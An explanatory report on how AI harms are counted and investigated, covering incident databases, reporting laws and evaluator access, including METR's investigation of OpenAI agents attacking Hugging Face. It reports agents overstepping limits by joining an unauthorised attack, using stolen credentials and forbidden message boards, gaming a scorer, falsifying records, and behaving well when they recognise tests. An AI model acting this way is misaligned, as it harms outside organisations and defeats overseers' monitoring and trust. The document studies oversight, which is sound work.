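Incident databases record the harm that AI systems have done in the world, whereas capability tests measure what an AI model can do under controlled conditions. Two of the best-known databases draw mainly on news reports. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

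*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor in spring 2026. The database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards. The OECD's total is about ten times larger because the OECD finds cases differently and accepts many that the AI Incident Database would reject, not because it found ten times as much harm.

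### From a news article to an incident

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. The project asks for doubtful cases too and leaves the filtering to its editors. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, according to Mengesha and colleagues, though some also run searches. The coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

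*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses Incident 1558 as an example. In that incident, the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors.

The submitter enters the report's web address, title, author, date and full text, and labels it an "incident" or an "issue". An issue is a harm that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has detected. An editor then searches the database for the law firm, the name of the case and similar terms. If the event is already there, the editor adds the report to the existing incident.

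If the event is new, the editor decides whether it qualifies. It must be a specific event with an identifiable AI system, some harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped cause the harm, so the editor considers whether much the same thing would probably have happened without the AI. The bankruptcy motion qualifies because the errors reached a court. If a lawyer had caught them in a private draft, the editor would normally have classified them as a product error or an issue.

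The editor dates the incident to 9 April 2026, when the firm filed the motion, even if the press reported it later. The editor lists Sullivan & Cromwell as the organisation that used the AI, and the parties to the bankruptcy case as people harmed. The editor can't name OpenAI or any other company as the developer unless a source identifies the tool. If a court later punished the firm, the editor would add the ruling to Incident 1558 as another report rather than count it as a new incident.

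Researchers can then classify the incident. In a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, two annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review their work. Mistakes still happen, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the same database and uses a language model to sort them by risk, cause and severity. It adds no new events, so it isn't an independent check on the total.

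The editors don't establish whether each allegation is true, and many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They also have to decide whether related events count as one incident or several. In McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), incident 3 is a single entry that combines 18 reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

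McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed finer categories after a backlog built up of reports that didn't qualify as incidents. One of these categories, the variant, is a separate event that involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors may still create a new incident for such an event if merging it with the first would hide something important, such as a different place or official response.

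### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD collects and classifies AI incidents mostly with software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also classify each article individually, and the event takes the label given to the majority of its articles. For example, an event first classified as an incident is listed as a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

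The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

On 12 November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed India's agreement to fund a group of AI-enabled intelligence satellites as a hazard, though the satellites had harmed nobody. The entry raised the OECD's combined total of incidents and hazards by one but did not change its count of incidents. The AI Incident Database would probably have left the agreement out. Of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's site at that time, 9 were incidents and 11 were hazards. A reporter who called all 20 "incidents" would more than double the number of cases in which the OECD thought harm had occurred. The same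 mistake is easy to make with the combined total, which had reached about 19,000.

The two collections also treat unproven claims differently. Two of the 20 entries were about suspected cheating with AI-enabled glasses in South Korean exams. The OECD's software labelled both as hazards because nobody had confirmed the cheating. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm, so its editors might have recorded an incident. Both OECD entries covered the same tax accountants' exam, so the suspected cheating in that exam was counted twice.

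Duplicate entries are a known weakness of the OECD's incident monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to become separate events. Press coverage often lasts much longer, especially if a case goes to court. In November, the monitor listed a new incident for a lawsuit that advocacy groups had filed against several AI companies over earlier cyberattacks. The AI Incident Database normally adds a lawsuit to the entry for the event it concerns.

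A long-term chart may also contain a break at November 2024, when the OECD changed its method. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which used a looser definition of an incident and older software. The OECD has been reclassifying its earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, a rise or fall around that date may come from the change in method.

### Why the count can rise without more harm

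The AI Index, an annual review from Stanford University, reported 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. The increase could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that people reported a larger share of the harm.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up for the database and judged to fit the definition. If half the remaining cases passed each stage, only one in 64 would appear in the database. If journalists then became so interested in AI that they reported every recorded case, the count would double even though the amount of harm had stayed the same.

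Incidents that easily get into databases tend to be sudden and dramatic, with an English-speaking victim who can attract attention. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes may never be recorded, because no single victim has the money to pursue the case and no journalist hears of it.

The editors' own research also affects the figures. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and 148 between May and July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news for earlier cases. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but a reader who took the count literally would conclude that Kosovo had an extraordinary problem with AI.

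The growth of AI news explains part of any rise in reported incidents. The OECD notes on its site that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of the coverage over time. Comparing shares adjusts for the overall growth in reporting, but the shares still depend on what editors choose to print, so a theme can lose share because another became more newsworthy.

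Both collections depend on the press, like the newspapers' lists of police killings, so comparing them doesn't reveal events that no journalist covered. To find such events, a researcher would need a different kind of source, such as hospital records, complaints to regulators or a company's own logs.

### One question, four answers

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, a harm that newspapers rarely report. Their count depended almost entirely on the source they used.

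| Source and method | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching incidents | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from usage data, conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD's 77 entries yielded only three cases because most repeated the same stories, covered lawsuits or discussed chatbots in general. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover many harms. Only six of its 12 incidents in 2025 concerned individuals. Two others described dangerous conversations across whole platforms, which raised the estimated number of harms in the 12 entries to between 10,014 and 110,025.

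For the fourth answer, Mengesha and colleagues started from figures published by OpenAI. The company reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported how often different versions of ChatGPT responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the default version did so about 60% of the time until July 2025, and about 8% by the end of that year. They applied these rates to an estimate of all American chatbot users.

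Relevant conversations rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%, but the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds because many more people were using chatbots. A raw count of bad responses would have shown only the increase. But someone deciding how many crisis counsellors to employ needs that count, and the lower rate should not reassure them.

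These estimates are rough. When the team ran simulations to allow for errors in its figures, use rose while harm per conversation fell in 59% of them, both rose in 10%, and the trends were too weak to classify in 32%. The team also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. OpenAI had published its data voluntarily and decided which responses counted as bad, so outsiders could not check the figures or make the company update them.

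### What developers choose to disclose

Developers are also the main source of information on what their AI agents do during tests and internal use, though outsiders sometimes learn of an incident first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

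In another case, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The public therefore did not know about the first breach for about three months or more. ITPro described a "wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website, and reported that misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular had led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

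A chart of these cases by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase in the summer of 2026, while one by date of occurrence would begin earlier and look less dramatic. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the event where it can, but the OECD's software works from each day's news. Analysts must also decide whether to count Anthropic's disclosure as one incident, because it was a single announcement, or as three, because three organisations were affected. Atherton and McGregor generally prefer separate entries when sources document the victims and dates independently.

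The AI Incident Database accepts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Its editors record a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases in which safeguards worked, but it may also exclude some of the most useful warnings. If a developer's monitoring software stopped an agent from attacking another company, the editors might leave the event out, even though it would show what the agent had been trying to do. California's count of 80 incidents at OpenAI could therefore be larger than any public list even if both are accurate.

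One company's disclosures can also create a trend. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC received about 67,000 reports related to AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. Amazon sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports, after finding the material in data it had collected to train its AI models.

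The roughly fifteenfold increase is therefore weak evidence of how many people were using AI to make such images. Most of the reports concerned images that Amazon had found by scanning training data, which were counted as "AI-related" along with images that AI had produced. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanning to flag too much, which produced many false positives. According to NCMEC, Amazon's reports also lacked the information investigators needed about where the material came from. The total could fall sharply if Amazon scanned less data in 2026, even if more people were making abuse images with AI, and it could rise again if other developers started scanning as Amazon did.

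Amazon was right to search, and a company that reports nothing may not have searched. Publishing the figures by company and type of material would let readers distinguish a change in one company's practice from a change in the crime.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Several new laws require developers to report serious incidents, including those the press hasn't covered. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that employers use to select job applicants. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

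| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
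| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
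| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. An outside monitor may learn from a summary that a state received four reports, but not which companies were involved or whether the monitor already knew about the incidents from the press.

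Some secrecy is reasonable. A report may describe a security hole that the company hasn't fixed, and engineers may write more frankly if they know competitors and lawyers won't read it. These reasons weaken with time, and an authority could publish most of a report once the company has repaired the fault.

The definitions also leave large gaps. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might fit none of these categories. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the EU's definition for excluding many harms that most people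 would consider serious.

The deadlines in California and New York also start only when the developer discovers the incident or determines that it occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI the first to report it. A company with poor internal monitoring may discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. California offsets this a little by letting members of the public report incidents to the same office.

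American rules for driverless cars give outsiders much more information. Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the data but lets companies withhold some details as confidential. Mengesha and colleagues rank crash filings of this kind among the strongest evidence of harm, since an analyst can read the number of crashes directly from them. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has also announced that its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. An outsider can use the crash data and mileage to estimate whether Waymo's cars are crashing more often per mile. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet make a similar calculation for their agents.

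## What evaluators learn when a company lets them in

Only a developer has full records of how its AI agents behave inside the company, but it can invite evaluators to examine those records. Evaluators who can only send questions to an unreleased model may discover that it can sabotage software. To find out whether the company would notice, they also need access to its logs, its staff and the systems that monitor the model in use.

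### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. More access can reduce both false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they report one the model doesn't have.

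Suppose a team wants to know whether a company's new coding agent could sabotage the company's software, and whether it would. With black-box access, the team can ask the agent to try. A single success would show that it can. A refusal would be less informative, because a filter may have blocked the request. Some companies therefore lend evaluators a version without filters, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

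The agent may also behave well only because it has recognised the test. A team that saw only its actions could wrongly conclude that it was trustworthy, whereas its written reasoning might reveal that it knew it was being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly reasoned that it was facing a test and decided not to misbehave. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this kind of awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models.

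Fine-tuning also helps evaluators avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability may remain. If the team can fine-tune the agent, it can get it to attempt the sabotage in earnest and see how well it does. Without fine-tuning, the team may conclude that the agent lacks an ability that a thief with a copy of the weights could soon bring out. ARC ran this risk in 2023, when it had to test GPT-4 without fine-tuning it.

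A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal calculations. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers reduced a model's awareness of the test. A team testing only the unaltered model would have thought it safer than it was. Grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, can also help. Evaluators who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can distinguish a model that nearly produced a dangerous answer from one that lacked the knowledge to produce it.

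Evaluators can use a company's documents to correct a misreading of its results. The company may report a low score for sabotage without mentioning that it tested a version of the agent trained to refuse. Its records would show which version it used. They might also show that the agent had practised on similar problems, which would make a high score weaker evidence of general ability.

Evaluators can misunderstand a company's documents if they don't know how the company compiled them. For example, a folder of incident logs may look complete even though the search that produced it missed most of the incidents, and the evaluators could then conclude that sabotage was rare. An employee who knows how the search worked could correct this in a short conversation.

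Finally, the company may have a written rule that software checks everything the agent does. Unless the team can test the live system, it could mistakenly believe that the rule works in practice. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for an October study. Both exercises revealed previously unidentified weaknesses in the companies' oversight of their agents.

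More time can prevent errors at any of these stages, because evaluators can repeat a surprising test or fix a faulty one. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They place evaluations of more than 20 business days at the longer end of the range.

Charnock and colleagues sort these arrangements into three access levels:

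- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a small update to an existing model.
- AL2 adds a partial view of the internals and substantial information, and suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information. They suggest it for a very large advance, or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

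The more access a company gives evaluators, the more risk it takes. Someone can use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out details of its design. An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, escorts and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

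### The AI Assurance Levels

Even with white-box access, evaluators may depend on the company to choose which model and which records they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors take more of the company's claims on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
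|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
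| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

An audit's level describes how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditors into a wrong conclusion, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, and a developer with excellent safeguards might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

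Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A finding can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose that such a finding lapse automatically, and that auditors combine occasional thorough reviews with continuous automated checks.

Several of the 48 contributors work for AI evaluation organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain influence from the proposal. Cotra's objection to the word "auditing" applies especially to AAL-4. The lower end of the scale is still useful because it gives evaluators a standard way to state how much they took on trust.

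### Why evaluators look beyond finished models

Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm during internal use. The danger also depends on what the model can access and how closely people supervise it. An agent that can read a few files under close supervision poses less risk than the same agent with an administrator's password and no supervision. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole organisation, including its computers and how it makes decisions about safety.

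*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the company. It recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development and use. It argues that evaluators on site can follow up unexpected findings more easily, and that the company can protect sensitive material better by keeping it on site. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspection.

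Outsiders can't replace a company's own safety staff. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that internal teams know their systems far better. Apollo Research concedes that developers also know their training runs better, but argues that they may lack expertise in scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. Outside specialists could build that expertise by examining training at several companies. This would only work if such reviews became normal practice, because one cooperative company would give them too little to compare.

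The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that evaluators should look at companies' internal use of models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. A programme that tested only finished products would not have included that model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release in June.

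### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates by itself without any human's knowledge or permission.

All four companies supplied the same broad kinds of evidence. Besides the most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, METR received non-public information about:

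- the models' abilities;
- how the company used AI internally;
- how it monitored that use;
- how quickly its AI was progressing.

METR combined this with its own tests of internal and public models and with published research. It also included the results of its March test of Anthropic's monitoring, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. METR said it would like to do similar work with other companies.

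METR grouped the evidence under means (the harmful actions that agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could reliably withstand the company's security and monitoring. METR expected their ability to do so to improve substantially in the following months.

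An outsider could not have tested the best internal models or known how the companies monitored their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These incidents gave METR some evidence of what agents did during real work, which a laboratory test could not provide.

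METR could not check everything the companies told it. It had direct access to the models but did not work inside the companies' live systems. If a company had overstated how well it monitored its models, METR might have been unable to tell. METR said the pilot had not been designed to hold the companies robustly to account.

The companies and METR divided control over the results. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. A company could also remove or anonymise information about itself. But METR wrote the public report and could publish it without the companies' approval, which some of its earlier agreements had required. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes to improve accuracy or add information.

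METR decided which removals were important enough to mention. It acknowledged that it had not specifically noted the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims, because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR said its need for good working relationships had affected these decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

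Each company could also leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same list of four participants. There is no evidence that this happened, but the arrangement means the report can't show how common serious problems are across the industry. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a second risk assessment exercise ran from August to October 2026.

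### Three visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July attack was narrower and had much more detailed evidence. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to the attack. METR had published similar versions of the first six the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

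Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's premises that evening with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. They expected to spend two days there. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, each recording what one agent had thought and done. Late on the last day, they also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission. They told OpenAI in their first report that they couldn't yet draw confident conclusions.

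On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if their report could state what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting everything would take much longer. It invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions about the data they already had.

During that visit, the investigators checked how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

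OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. Another six probably came from agents in the collection, and the investigators couldn't identify the writer of the last one. They estimated that they now had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

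This was a good test of whether the two collections matched, but it could not show whether they were complete, because OpenAI had supplied both. If OpenAI had removed an agent's transcript and all of that agent's messages, a random sample of the remaining messages would not have revealed the gap. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

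### What the agents had been trying to do

The logs showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs in the test can't be hacked the way the instructions require.

Early reports said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and most in both. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

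Many agents already had a way to produce a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by forbidden means. They were trying to defeat a check that, as METR understood it, OpenAI had never set up. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its servers, but not this mistaken belief.

The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group, and no agent did either. They also found small false entries that agents had created as experiments in at least 7% of the transcripts. The agents didn't seem to be trying to falsify their reasoning, so it was especially useful evidence.

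### Using AI to read the logs

The three investigators could not have read all the evidence in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators read selected passages and checked what they could. They ran 12 searches over the full collection but did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of them.

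They caught several mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials and described a malicious change as harmless, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

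GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected a lie. They said they were less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people could examine by hand. Without AI, though, an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available.

### What OpenAI excluded, removed and changed

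OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
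- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs worked.

They also couldn't run new experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

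OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published version identifies these removals, which it attributes to the protection of intellectual property:

- OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others.
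- It removed figures about the size of the transcripts and experiments.
- It removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model.
- It removed details of how often the agents' working environments restarted, how the agents studied these restarts and how METR counted them.

METR said the details about restarts were not important for understanding the incident. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report noted.

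OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It does not list those changes, so readers can't tell whether they made the report more accurate or more favorable to OpenAI. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their decisions about the draft, but they stood by their main claims.

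METR published the report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

### How much assurance a short visit provides

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could remove material and refuse to invite the investigators again, while gaining good publicity from having let them in. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

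The investigation's history supports the complaint about time. The team did not learn until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had published the first report and stopped there, the public would have had an independent account without one of its most important findings. The investigators had warned OpenAI that their evidence was incomplete, but a reader who saw only the headline could have missed that warning.

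Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice and that the result was much better than a report from OpenAI alone. This is a fair defence, because the investigators corrected the early account of the agents' motives, measured the gaps in OpenAI's data and got the company to fill most of them. Someone without access to the transcripts could not have done any of this.

The criticism of the AI analysis is harder to answer, because the analysis came from a model that had cooperated with the attackers. The method could therefore fail when AI systems protect one another, which is the case that matters most. Investigators could repeat part of the work with another company's model or with an open-weight model they run themselves. One commenter asked whether OpenAI would have allowed this, and the report doesn't include an answer.

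The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did over about a week and why, but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards now work, because the investigators were not allowed to assess them. The Frontier Risk Report is broader, but it relies more on what the companies say about themselves. Neither could meet the standard that Brundage and colleagues set for AAL-4, which requires ruling out deception by a developer.

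Longer placements would deal with part of the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access and a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators could then return to a puzzling result without waiting for another invitation, and check whether the company had fixed the flaws they found. They would still need enough people. The October test of OpenAI's monitoring lasted three weeks, much longer than the visits after the Hugging Face attack, but only two people carried it out.

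## The terms on which evaluators may publish and speak to staff

Evaluators working inside a company are bound by a contract, and its terms can change what the public learns even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator plants 40 acts of sabotage in a company's code to test the software that monitors its AI agents. The monitor catches 28 and misses all 12 written in one programming language.

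A confidentiality clause stops the evaluator from publishing the figures or naming the language. The company chooses which staff she may interview, so she meets the engineer who built the monitor but not the one who complained about it. If the company has to approve the report, it can delay approval until after it releases its next model. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may write "room for improvement" instead of "serious weakness".

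The public then reads, correctly, that the monitor caught most of the sabotage and could be improved. But nobody outside learns that an agent writing in that language could have escaped detection every time.

Concern about losing access can influence what evaluators publish even if no developer threatens them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not a company says so. METR has admitted that concern for its relations with developers influenced how it drafted two reports in 2026.

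### METR's earlier reports on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out in August 2025. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed on LessWrong what METR had removed:

- details and wording from an "assurance checklist", in which METR asks a developer to confirm facts that its conclusions depend on;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

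Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as formal oversight. But the checklist matters to a sceptical reader because it shows where METR relied on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI still had a right of approval in June 2026. METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Lawyers may need to check a report for trade secrets, but it is less clear why a communications team should have to approve it.

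Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025, when it wrote a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company or its research. It gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked for a public opinion on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

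- their general nature and extent;
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR agreed that the passages were commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and that publishing them would have added little transparency.

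METR asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted subject, the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. Readers didn't get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

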